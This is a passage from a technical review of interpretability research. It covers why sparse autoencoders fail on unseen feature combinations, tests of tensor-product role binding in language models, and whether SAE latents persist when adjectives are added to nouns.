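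The amortisation gap is the difference between the code from a single pass through the encoder and the best sparse code for the same dictionary. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a standard SAE encoder has this gap even in some cases where exact recovery is possible. They also tested several methods on 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. When they supplied the true dictionary, inferring the code separately for each input recovered the codes best. These tests did not withhold any combinations of features.

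A more powerful encoder does not necessarily help with new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder in their three-feature example. The encoder then recovered the latents almost perfectly on the training pairs, but it encoded every activation from the held-out pair as one of the training pairs, a mistake that nothing in training had penalised.

### Swapping one component at a time

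The larger experiments used 50 to 10,000 features, usually with ten active at a time. In training, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list. In the test, it appeared with features from the second half, which had also appeared in training but never with feature 1.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured recovery by matching each latent to a different true feature and averaging the correlations between the strengths of each pair. They also trained a classifier on each method's codes to predict whether feature 1 was above 0.5. Guessing would be right half the time on the held-out combinations.

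An SAE can fail because of its encoder or its dictionary, so they changed these one at a time. They ran FISTA on the SAE's own dictionary, starting either from zero or from the encoder's output. They also tried classical dictionary learning, which alternates between computing codes with FISTA and adjusting the dictionary to reduce reconstruction error. Finally, they ran FISTA with the true dictionary as an oracle baseline.

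| Method | Dictionary | Inference | Approximate correlation with true features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | learned by the SAE | encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| SAE with FISTA | learned by the SAE | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |
| Classical dictionary learning | learned with FISTA | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| Oracle | true directions | FISTA | 0.95 |

Replacing the encoder made little difference for most SAEs, but replacing the dictionary made a large difference. The starting point for FISTA did not matter after 100 steps. Changing its penalty weight helped modestly, and correcting the lengths of the dictionary columns did not help. The main problem was that the columns pointed in the wrong directions.

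On the held-out combinations, the classifier was about 97 per cent accurate with the oracle's codes. With up to 500 features, it reached 92 per cent with classical dictionary learning, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations. More data didn't help the SAEs much. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the correlation for ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed at around 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 training examples, while the correlation for classical dictionary learning rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000.

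A method can perform well on one question without recovering the features. With 10,000 features, linear readouts trained to predict the strength of every feature had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true strengths. Yet the readout for feature 1 tended to rank inputs where that feature was above 0.5 higher than inputs where it was not.

Most of these SAEs had not learned the parts, since their correlations were low even on familiar combinations. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether an SAE that *has* learned the parts can recognise them in new combinations. The TopK SAE is more informative because, with 100 features, it had learned good approximations to the parts. Its dictionary columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, but only about half of the latents that its encoder activated were correct. FISTA on the same dictionary reached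 a correlation of about 0.87 on the new combinations, so the main problem in this case was the encoder.

### Two explanations for the failure

The TopK result may help explain why two versions of the paper reach different conclusions. In the conference abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute poor results on new combinations to the amortisation gap, and report that per-input inference substantially improves them, even with an SAE's dictionary. In an updated version of the full paper, they instead identify the dictionary as the limiting factor and conclude that replacing the encoder does not close the gap. But in the appendix they still report consistent improvements from per-input inference, especially on new combinations, and in one passage they call the encoder the bottleneck. The experiments support the dictionary explanation for most of the SAEs, but not for the TopK SAE with 100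 features.

The explanations are also partly compatible. An SAE trains its encoder and dictionary together, so a poor encoder can lead to a poor dictionary. Replacing the encoder after training wouldn't reveal this, because the dictionary would already be poor. The updated paper suggests something similar when it attributes the problem to the "amortisation of dictionary learning". O'Neill and colleagues provide some support. When they had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, either a more powerful encoder or per-input inference during training improved the match with the true dictionary by about 10 per cent.

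Neither explanation accounts for the results with many features. At 5,000 features, the columns from classical dictionary learning had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true directions. The TopK SAE lost its advantage, and only 3 per cent of the latents it activated were correct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the key unsolved problem.

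However, the comparison across sizes used 5,000 training examples throughout. With ten features active at a time, each feature appeared in about 500 examples when there were 100 features, but in only about ten when there were 5,000 features. The methods may have failed because they had too little data on each feature, not because large dictionaries are inherently hard to learn. The oracle avoids this problem because it doesn't have to learn a dictionary.

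The settings were also harder than in some earlier experiments. In the experiments with 100 features here, 10 per cent of features were active at once, compared with about 1 per cent in the data from which Sharkey and colleagues recovered features.

### Tests on language models

There was already evidence that SAEs perform poorly on unfamiliar inputs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They compared probes trained on the activations of Gemma 2 9B with probes trained on SAE latents. Each SAE probe used up to 128 latents, those whose average activity differed most between the two classes. Under ordinary conditions, SAE probes outperformed the other methods on only 2.2 per cent of the datasets.

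For eight tasks, the researchers changed the inputs after training, for example by translating sentences or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations generally performed better on the changed inputs than the SAE probes did. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". In English, the best latent was more active on a sentence with the phrase than on one without it 99 per cent of the time. After translation into French, this fell to 64 per cent, and the latent did not fire at all on the French translation of the phrase.

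Removing seemingly irrelevant latents from the SAE probe improved it only slightly on this task, so Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the latents themselves were the main problem. The latent for "living room" behaved like a composed latent for "living room, in English". But translation is not a clean test of new combinations, because it changes the words as well as the language. The model might not have a language-independent feature for living rooms at the layer they studied.

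Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar problem when detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar user prompts, where SAEs did worse than linear probes. The team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority partly because of this result.

These comparisons may understate what SAEs have learned. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, pointed out that the model might represent a concept with a few features at a layer other than the one probed. At the probed layer, an ordinary probe could still combine many weak clues, but an SAE probe limited to a few latents could not. Someone who replied agreed in principle but doubted that this would make much difference. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even a model's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage.

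Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran their own comparison on eight text-classification datasets, using Pythia-70M with 2,048 latents and Gemma 2 2B with 16,384. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Linear probe | SAE | Classical dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, classical dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. Its average lead over the probe was only 0.17 percentage points on both Gemma and Pythia. On Pythia, that is about 14 of the 8,000 test examples, and the dictionaries were trained on 50,000 tokens. More importantly, none of the datasets withheld a known combination of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark for natural language that does, so they present these results only as evidence that per-input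 inference is practical on a language model.

Other work has found mixed results from using per-input inference with the dictionaries of existing SAEs. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied a similar algorithm to Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, and the unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 per cent. This suggests that the encoder was not the main obstacle to reconstruction. But *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites an experiment on Pythia-160M in which per-input inference improved a probe-based score and, generally, the results of interventions.

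Per-input inference might also find features that the network itself cannot use, which was Bricken and colleagues' worry about stronger methods. O'Neill and colleagues think this worry does not justify restricting SAEs to simple encoders, because the activations are themselves the result of many layers of computation.

The synthetic experiments also assume that parts always add up in the same way. In a language model, the activation for a new combination might include an extra term, like the vector $u$ for "nest egg", that appears only when both parts are present. An SAE trained without that combination could not have learned the term, and even a perfect dictionary of the individual parts would leave it out. A failure on held-out text would therefore be hard to interpret without first checking that the network represents the new combination as a sum of familiar directions.

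## Whether trained networks bind parts to roles

An SAE should find echo features in a network that binds parts to a few fixed roles, but not in one that only adds the parts together. Whether to expect echo features therefore depends on which of these trained networks do. The most direct test is to fit a formula for role-filler binding to a network's activations, then check whether the network still works when the formula's output replaces those activations.

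### Replacing activations with a formula

McCoy and colleagues call their version of this test DISCOVER. It approximates an activation vector $h$ by

$$\hat h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}\Big) + b,$$

where $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ the vector for its role. The sum is Smolensky's tensor product representation, and $\mathrm{vec}$ lays the resulting matrix out as a list. $W$ and $b$ then stretch, rotate and shift it to match the network's own coordinates. The experimenter decides which fillers and roles each input contains. Training chooses the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ so that $\hat h$ is as close as possible to $h$, and leaves the network itself unchanged.

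The second step feeds $\hat h$ to the rest of the network. Substitution accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the network then produces exactly the right output. This accuracy can differ greatly from the share of variance that the formula explains. In one network that Zhang and McCoy studied, which reversed lists of numbers, the formula explained only 83 per cent of the variance, yet the network made no errors when given the formula's vectors.

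McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky introduced the method in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations* (2019) and applied it to sentence encoders and to recurrent networks, which read an input one item at a time. In the 2026 work, McCoy and colleagues started with a similar case, training ten recurrent networks to reverse lists of up to six letters. In each network, an encoder turns the list into a single vector, and a decoder writes out the reversed list from that vector alone. All ten reversed new lists without error, so the vector must record which letters occur and where.

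It is less obvious how the network represents where a letter is in the list. McCoy and colleagues tried five role schemes, shown here for the letter M in the list Q M Z C.

| Role scheme | Role of M |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second |
| Right-to-left | third from the end |
| Bidirectional | second, and third from the end |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z |
| Bag of words | the same as every other letter |

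With bidirectional roles, substitution accuracy was at least 99.98 per cent for every network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did badly, which makes sense because the decoder has to start with the last letter. The bag-of-words scheme also did badly.

### What a good fit shows

A formula like this could easily fail. With left-to-right roles, for example, it requires that

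$$h(\text{QMZ}) - h(\text{QS}) + h(\text{VS}) = h(\text{VMZ}),$$

because every pair that appears on the left but not on the right cancels. Nothing forces a non-linear network to obey this. Extra parameters are not enough to make the formula work either, since the neighbour scheme has 729 possible roles and did worse than the bidirectional scheme, which has 21.

However, a good fit doesn't identify the roles uniquely. A bidirectional formula can fit a network that uses only left-to-right positions, because the formula can ignore the right-to-left half of each role. A good fit also doesn't identify the binding scheme. McCoy and colleagues note that circular convolution and the other major vector symbolic architectures are all special cases of the formula. They claim only that the resulting vectors have tensor product structure, not that networks compute tensor products.

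A good fit may not even show that the network binds systematically. If the filler vectors are linearly independent, and so are the role vectors, all their products are linearly independent too. $W$ can therefore send each product to any vector, so the formula has a free vector for every filler-role pair, like a list of unrelated echo features. Zhang and McCoy's experiments on sentences allow this, because they use 128 dimensions for 82 words and four for three roles. Their fit can show that an activation is a sum of one vector per pair, but not that the vectors for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" have anything in common.

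The test therefore needs three controls. Comparison with a bag-of-words scheme shows whether roles matter, and comparison with rival schemes that have at least as many parameters shows whether the choice of roles matters. Leaving some pairs out of the fit and then predicting them shows whether pairs share fillers and roles. McCoy and colleagues use all three. Zhang and McCoy leave out pairs but do not compare role schemes.

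### Small networks

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. One kind was a transformer whose decoder had access to only one of the encoder's vectors. An ordinary transformer keeps a vector for each letter, so it may never have to pack several letters into one vector.

With bidirectional roles, average substitution accuracy was above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3 per cent in the other. The bag-of-words scheme failed in all twelve. But it fitted well when McCoy and colleagues trained the networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task that does not depend on the letters' original order. The test can therefore also identify a network whose task does not require binding.

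### What a full stop records

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, by which point the model has read the whole sentence. They studied seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, at five layers each. To measure what information the vector contains, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from it. The decoder was perfect on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually reproduced, word for word, more than 85 per cent of lists of three to five nouns and more than half of a set of complex sentences.

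They then gave the same decoder vectors from the formula. It still decoded the simple sentences perfectly when the roles were subject, verb and object. On lists, vectors built with bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real ones. Using the previous noun as the role worked much worse, even though it gave the formula 301 roles instead of 12. For complex sentences, a word's position worked much better as a role than its place in the grammar. The full stop therefore seems to record mainly word order, and an echo feature there might mean "duck as second word" rather than "duck as subject".

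The decoder did better on complex sentences with the formula's vectors than with the real ones it was trained on. The decoder's accuracy rose from 71 to 96 per cent at the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. McCoy and colleagues think the model binds words to roles imprecisely, and that the formula gives a clean version of the same structure. This supports their view that networks only approximate symbol systems. But the formula starts from the correct words and positions, and its vectors leave out everything else about the activation. That could be noise or information the model needs for other purposes, such as predicting the next sentence.

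In Zhang and McCoy's tests on sentences like "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained 90 to 94 per cent of the variance in three embedding models, but only 64 to 74 per cent at the full stop in three language models. The SAEs they constructed from the same formula explained 98 to 99 per cent in those language models. One likely reason is that an SAE's latents can vary in strength from input to input, whereas the formula treats each word as either present or absent. The SAEs' high scores are therefore weaker evidence for binding than they seem.

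### GPT-OSS on symbolic tasks

The full-stop experiments show what a newly trained decoder can extract, but not whether the language model uses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS-20B on six tasks that it performed itself. The model had to solve short arithmetic problems and syllogisms, predict the output of small Python programs, and rewrite sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. Its accuracy was 76 per cent on syllogisms, 94 per cent on passives and above 96 per cent on the other four tasks.

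For each task, they fitted one formula per layer. They then replaced the model's vectors for the changing part of the prompt at all 25 layers and let the model answer. In the best role scheme, each token's vector contains that token and all earlier ones. A token's role depends on both its own position and the position of the token whose vector contains it, so in "the tall poet helped the spy", "tall" has one role in the vector for "poet" and another in the vector for "spy".

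With these roles, accuracy was never more than 2.4 percentage points below the model's. The other schemes, including those in which each vector contains only its own token, did worse on every task. This suggests that individual vectors hold several bound pairs at once.

However, the experimenters supply the roles, using a parser written for each task. In the Python task, for example, a role can be "second letter in the list assigned to x". The formula therefore describes what the vectors contain after the model has analysed the input, but not how the model works out which list belongs to which variable.

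### Editing one pair at a time

If activations are sums of bound pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the rest alone. To turn the list Q M Z into Q M U, one computes

$$h' = h - W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{Z}}\,r_{3}^{\top}) + W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{U}}\,r_{3}^{\top}),$$

where $r_3$ is the role of third letter. Soulos and colleagues introduced this technique in 2020 and called it constituent surgery. McCoy and colleagues found that it worked almost perfectly in the small networks. In GPT-OSS, they edited every vector that should contain the pair, across tokens and layers.

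| Edit in GPT-OSS | Correct new answer |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |
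| Average over 31 kinds of edit | 90.3% |

After the edit that moves an adjective, the model treats "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones. This is better evidence of binding than a good fit, because the same word remains in the representation and only its role changes. Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed, so the roles in these tasks depend on more than word order.

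McCoy and colleagues also tried changing only the edited token's vectors. This worked almost as well for replacing a word, but much less well for changing its role. In GPT-OSS, a word's identity seems to be held mostly in its own token's vectors, while its role is spread over the vectors of other tokens. An SAE applied to one token at a time would then capture only part of the binding.

Zhang and McCoy used the formula to imitate activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Their prompts had the form "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". They added the difference that the formula predicts between an actor and a linguist, instead of copying the activation from a prompt about a linguist. In three language models, the effects matched those of ordinary patching almost exactly, with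 correlations of at least 0.9998.

Part of this agreement is unavoidable. At the token "actor", the model has processed only "the actor", so in these prompts the vector there depends only on the noun. The formula needs only one vector per noun to reproduce it, so agreement at this token doesn't test binding. Agreement at the last token is more informative because the model has processed the whole sentence by then. Patching at the last token is effective in the later layers.

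### Pairs left out of the fit

To test for systematic binding, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without certain letter-position pairs, such as C in third place, and then applied it to lists containing those pairs. The formula can produce the missing vectors only if the network combines letters and positions by a rule. The researchers confirmed this on artificial models whose structure they knew.

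A decoder might succeed by elimination, so the results need a baseline that accounts for this. If a list contains $n$ missing pairs, and the decoder identifies which letters are left over but not where they go, it has a $1/n!$ chance of placing them all correctly. That chance is 1 for one missing pair and 1/6 for three, so only lists with several missing pairs give useful evidence.

On such lists, the formula did far better than the baseline for the full stops of all seven language models, and for every small network except the ordinary transformer on the interleaving task. In GPT-OSS, the formula also beat the baseline on every task except arithmetic. These results are the strongest evidence that networks do more than keep a separate direction for each word in each role.

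Zhang and McCoy report similar experiments, but their substitution scores are less convincing. They used lists of six numbers with 20 possible values, and held out one value at each position. Accuracy on lists with at least one held-out pair of value and position averaged 94.0 per cent. If those lists were otherwise random, about 88 per cent of them contain exactly one such pair, so guessing by elimination would give almost the same average, about 93.5 per cent. Some of their recurrent networks scored 100 per cent and others as little as 82 per cent.

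The variance explained gives better support, since it fell only from 95.2 to 92.9 per cent on these lists. If all positions matter equally, a formula with no information about one of six pairs should lose roughly a sixth of the variance. In the three embedding models, Zhang and McCoy left out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, and the variance explained fell from 97.3 to 95.1 per cent.

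None of this shows that the networks themselves can handle unfamiliar pairs, because the experimenters withheld pairs only from the formula, not from the networks' training. McCoy and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Linzen (2020) in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional representations only for combinations in their training data. For instance, the vectors for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" can fit a pattern, but if "queen" had been missing from the training data, its vector could not have been adjusted to fit.

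### Whether other methods follow from binding

Zhang and McCoy's larger claim is that role-filler structure explains why several interpretability methods work. Analogies are the simplest case. The difference between two sentences that differ only in their subject is

$$W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_{\text{lawyer}} - f_{\text{doctor}})\,r_{\text{subject}}^{\top}\big),$$

whatever the verb and object are, so the same difference should turn one subject into the other in any sentence. In one embedding model, such differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with each other and 0.94 with the formula's prediction.

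A linear probe can be built in three steps. The first approximately reverses $W$ to recover the matrix of bound pairs, the second unbinds the role of interest, and the third compares the resulting filler with each word's vector. All three are linear, so they combine into one set of probe weights that needs no training of its own. For the subject role, these probes were 99.7 per cent accurate on Qwen3-8B, compared with 99.9 per cent for trained probes, and 89.6 per cent accurate on ModernBERT, compared with 99.3 per cent.

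Constructed probes also failed in some of the same cases as trained ones. In a recurrent network that reversed lists, a trained probe identified the first number only 59 per cent of the time, and the constructed probe 57 per cent. Yet the network always reversed the list correctly, and almost always did so when given the formula's vectors. A decoder can evidently use information that a linear probe often fails to recover.

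These derivations show that the methods are consistent with binding, but most of the methods would work equally well without shared fillers. The cancellation behind analogies and the prediction for patching both need only a sum with one fixed vector per pair, so a list of unrelated features such as "doctor as subject" would give the same results. The main evidence for a systematic rule comes from the withheld pairs, and the success of the four methods adds little to it.

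### Identifiers and the colours of objects

A model could also bind without fixed roles, by using the matching identifiers that Wattenberg and Viégas discuss, which Feng and Steinhardt (2023) call binding IDs in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* One can test for them by swapping the identifiers of two tokens and leaving everything else unchanged. If the text mentions a yellow duck and a brown capybara, and the model's output after the swap describes the capybara as yellow, the model was relying on the identifiers.

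In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) credit Feng and Steinhardt with showing that information about roles can be recovered from a model's full activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt followed this in 2025 with propositional probes, which find a subspace of the activations that holds binding information. If a model assigned identifiers at random in each prompt, a formula with fixed role vectors would average them away and fail. But if the model assigns them in order, so that the first object mentioned always gets the same one, they would look just like roles. DISCOVER's success on fixed templates therefore does not rule out identifiers.

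Some results are negative. Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), reported that CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, has trouble binding attributes to objects. A model with this weakness might accept "a blue circle and a red square" as a caption for an image of a red circle and a blue square. McCoy and colleagues point out that this work tests behaviour rather than representations. CLIP compares a vector for the image with a vector for the caption, so the fault could lie in either vector or in how the two are aligned. The failure therefore does not show that the image vector lacks information about which object is red.

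### Looking for roles in the words a model might say

Dawlah and colleagues looked for binding in the workspace, a small part of a model's activations that other researchers had proposed for monitoring. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) described the workspace in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the J-lens, gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the activations. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say the word. The J-space part of an activation is an approximation built from a few of these directions. It accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping concepts within it strongly affects the model's behaviour.

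Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the workspace binds concepts to roles. A monitor would need this binding to distinguish a model's plan to deceive its user from a user's plan to deceive the model, because both involve the same concepts. Dawlah and colleagues tested for binding in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 3 12B and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They used 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, in which either person could be the agent (the one who acts) and either could come first. The models correctly named the agent 79, 88 and 99 per cent of the time, respectively.

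The first test was to train linear probes to detect a person's role from the activation at the end of the sentence. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of the probe's input | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of 16 dimensions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
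| J-space, 16 directions | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The roles are clearly in the activations, but the J-lens hardly captures them. More flexible probes did not change this. The lens may capture so little because it has a direction for "doctor" but none for "doctor as agent". Role could show up only through the strengths of ordinary words or through words about grammar. The strongest directions did include "noun", "verb" and "Passive".

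Probes trained on some pairs of people did not transfer to others. At the end of the sentence, even a probe on the full activation was right only 28 per cent of the time on a new pair. Dawlah and colleagues blame the probing setup, and tensor-product binding would explain at least why there was no transfer. Exchanging the doctor and the nurse changes the activation by

$$W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_{\text{doctor}} - f_{\text{nurse}})(r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{patient}})^{\top}\big),$$

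where the patient is the person acted on. A probe that detects this change depends on the difference between doctors and nurses, which says nothing about drivers and passengers. This does not explain why accuracy was below chance.

The second test pushed the activation along a direction associated with a person being the agent. In the two Gemma models, this changed whom the model named. On Gemma 3 12B, it moved the log-odds of naming that person by about 0.9 one way and 1.0 the other, while a random push had almost no effect. Dawlah and colleagues then tested whether the push narrowed the gap between sentences in which the person was the agent and sentences in which they were not. It narrowed the gap no more than a push for someone who was not in the sentence, and they conclude that the direction affects what the model reports but not how it binds.

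This conclusion is too strong. To check their editing method, they swapped one person for another in the J-space, which had almost no effect on any of the models. They acknowledge that the edits may have been too weak. The score can also be zero even when a push acts on the binding itself, because a push that makes the doctor seem more like the agent by the same amount in both kinds of sentence leaves the gap unchanged. In their worked example, the gap is about 10 in log-odds, so a push of about 1 may be too small to narrow it.

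The third test removed the ten strongest J-lens directions and compared how much this impaired naming the agent and recalling a person's profession. On Gemma 3 27B, removing them at the word for the person cut accuracy on roles from 99 to 74 per cent. The loss specific to binding was 27.5 per cent of the normal margin, compared with 0.6 per cent for random directions. Two other versions of the lens gave similar results. Removing the directions had no clear effect on Qwen.

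In Gemma 3 12B, the loss at the same word was 27.3 per cent, against 10.1 per cent for random directions. Dawlah and colleagues also count this model as showing no damage specific to binding, because the recall task was not matched in difficulty and accuracy on it fell too. The result is therefore hard to interpret, but it is not evidence that the J-space plays no part in binding.

Binding was therefore present in these models, since they usually answered correctly and probes could read the roles from their activations. The J-lens mostly could not detect it, although in at least one model the directions it finds seem to matter for binding. To settle what the steering result means, Dawlah and colleagues suggest first copying in the activation from a sentence with the roles reversed, which would show how large an effect a successful edit can have.

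## Whether the features found in language models combine predictably

A dictionary of latents is most useful if the latents behave the same way in different combinations. In a language model, this could mean that the latents for "shovel" stay active when the text says "yellow shovel". It could also mean that removing two latents changes the output by the sum of their separate effects. Neither property guarantees the other. If the latents' effects do not add, an SAE whose decoder has extra terms for pairs of latents might help.

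### Vectors that separate concepts but do not add

An early test concerned concept vectors, which are directions that stand for human concepts such as "red". Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, called them compositional if the vector for a combination is a weighted sum of the vectors for its parts:

$$R(\text{red sphere}) = w_1 R(\text{red}) + w_2 R(\text{sphere}), \qquad w_1, w_2 > 0.$$

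*Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability* (2026) later built almost the same condition into a method for learning concepts from a single picture.

Stein and colleagues labelled pictures of single objects by colour and shape, and used the average CLIP embedding of all red objects as the true vector for "red". They scored each picture by its cosine similarity to the vectors for two concepts, and tested how well a weighted sum of the scores picked out objects with both. The true vectors achieved an average precision of 1.000. Vectors from methods that do not use labels scored lower, with 0.891 for dictionary learning and 0.780 for a form of matrix factorisation, even though each vector from matrix factorisation was good at separating objects with its concept from objects without it.

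For example, suppose a red cube is at $(1, 1)$, a red sphere at $(1, -1)$, a blue cube at $(-1, 1)$ and a blue sphere at $(-1, -1)$. The vectors $(1, -0.9)$ for "red" and $(-1, -0.9)$ for "blue" each separate the colours perfectly, but their sum is $(0, -1.8)$, which points towards the spheres.

The true vectors for colours were roughly at right angles to those for shapes, so Stein and colleagues designed a method that forces the vectors for different attributes to be at right angles. It finds a subspace in which the data form clear clusters, treats the clusters as the values of one attribute, removes that subspace and repeats. It scored 1.000 on the coloured shapes, but on pictures of birds it scored 0.648, slightly below dictionary learning (0.650) and principal component analysis (0.663).

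However, the perfect score and the right angles don't show that CLIP adds parts, because the nine-unit code for coloured shapes would produce both with a separate unit for each combination. In that code, a red square is the only object with a high score for both "red" and "square". The average vectors for red objects and for squares are also exactly orthogonal once the overall average is subtracted.

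### Latents that disappear when a phrase grows

Bolik and colleagues tested whether the active set for a phrase is close to the union of the active sets for its parts. They first checked that an SAE can pass this test when activations really are sums of features. Their synthetic activations had 50 dimensions and up to 100 features, each present on a random 20 per cent of inputs. After training, they gave each SAE feature $i$ alone, feature $j$ alone and then both, and measured the overlap

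$$\frac{|S_{ij} \cap (S_i \cup S_j)|}{|S_{ij} \cup S_i \cup S_j|},$$

where $S_i$, $S_j$ and $S_{ij}$ are the three active sets. The score was usually between 0.8 and 1, and highest for wide SAEs. An SAE with a latent that replaces the latents for two individual features, as in Till's argument, would score 0 on that pair.

In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 features, SAEs with far fewer latents than features did badly, and scores rose sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features. Some SAEs passed with fewer than 5,000 latents. Passing may not mean that these SAEs had learned the features, because about 1,000 features were active at once during training, far too many for sparse recovery in 1,000 dimensions. Bolik and colleagues similarly warn that very narrow SAEs in another experiment may have scored well because many inputs activated the same few latents.

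They then turned to language models, using 200 nouns with five compatible adjectives each. They started with sentences such as "This is a shovel", added the adjectives one at a time, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. If $F_k$ is the active set with $k$ adjectives, the share of lost latents is

$$\frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}.$$

For example, if 50 latents are active on "shovel" and 15 of them are no longer active on it in "yellow shovel", the share is 30 per cent.

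The share of latents lost was typically between 20 and 60 per cent. It was lower in early layers and reached about 50 per cent in deep layers after a single adjective. Going from one adjective to five raised it by roughly 20 percentage points, but the first adjective usually removed the most latents. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents active, so it has to lose some when new ones become active. But the losses were also large in SAEs without this limit.

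The measure weights all active latents equally, so losing a barely active one counts as much as losing the strongest. If most of the lost latents were weak, these figures may overstate how much the noun's representation changed.

### How the latents are lost

A lost latent may have been active in an earlier layer, so Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to all the earlier layers while the model read the longer phrase. They also looked at each latent's value before the threshold that sets small or negative values to zero. A clearly negative value suggests that something in the activation opposes the latent, while a value near zero suggests only that the activation no longer matches it. The table gives the results after one adjective.

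| Model | Lost latents that were active in an earlier layer | Values of those latents at the noun |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | 50–80% in middle layers, usually fewer elsewhere | mostly near zero |
| GPT-2 small | 50–80% in middle layers, usually fewer elsewhere | no clear pattern |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 40% | more often near zero than negative |
| Mistral 7B | about 80% (few layers tested) | almost all negative |

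In the Gemma models, the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were usually active there on the noun itself, not just on other words. The network may therefore have used the information before the layer where the latent was missing. This evidence is indirect, because an SAE trained on one layer can give misleading results on another. Dorrell's condition on pairs of latents failed for some pairs when he applied an SAE to an earlier layer. We would also need to know, for comparison, how often the surviving latents had been active in earlier layers.

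The result for Mistral may partly reflect how Bolik and colleagues defined "near zero". The Gemma SAEs have a learned threshold for each latent, which provides a natural scale. For Mistral, the researchers chose a cutoff of 0.1, based on an argument about angles. A latent's value also depends on the length of the activation, so the same angle can give a value above or below the cutoff.

They considered two explanations for the losses, the first being interference from the directions the adjective adds. They simulated this by adding random combinations of up to 2,000 dictionary columns to the noun's activation. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, combinations with positive weights removed about as many latents as real adjectives did, but they did not reproduce the rise in deeper layers. In the other three models, the random combinations removed many latents whatever the signs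 of the weights. Real adjectives, by contrast, removed similar shares of latents in all the models.

The researchers also scaled each simulated disturbance to the length of the original activation. A single adjective probably changes the activation much less, so interference is even less likely to be the main cause.

The second explanation is feature absorption. If it is correct, Matryoshka SAEs should lose fewer latents, but the trends were similar across types of SAE. This comparison is imperfect because all the Gemma SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs and the other types came from other models, so a difference between the models could hide a difference between the SAEs.

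### Whether the noun should keep its features

The union test assumes that whatever the network represents about a shovel, it also represents about a yellow shovel. This is not always reasonable, because a network might represent the usual colour or material of shovels when the text does not mention one. "Yellow" or "plastic" would then correctly replace that default.

The activation on the noun also contains information about the surrounding words. If attention copies information from the previous word, as in Wattenberg and Viégas's toxicity example, the noun's activation may include an echo feature for "a" in "This is a shovel" and one for "yellow" in "This is a yellow shovel". Even an SAE that decomposed both activations perfectly would then lose the latent for "a" when the adjective is added. This could also help explain why the first adjective has the largest effect, since it turns a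 bare noun into a modified one.

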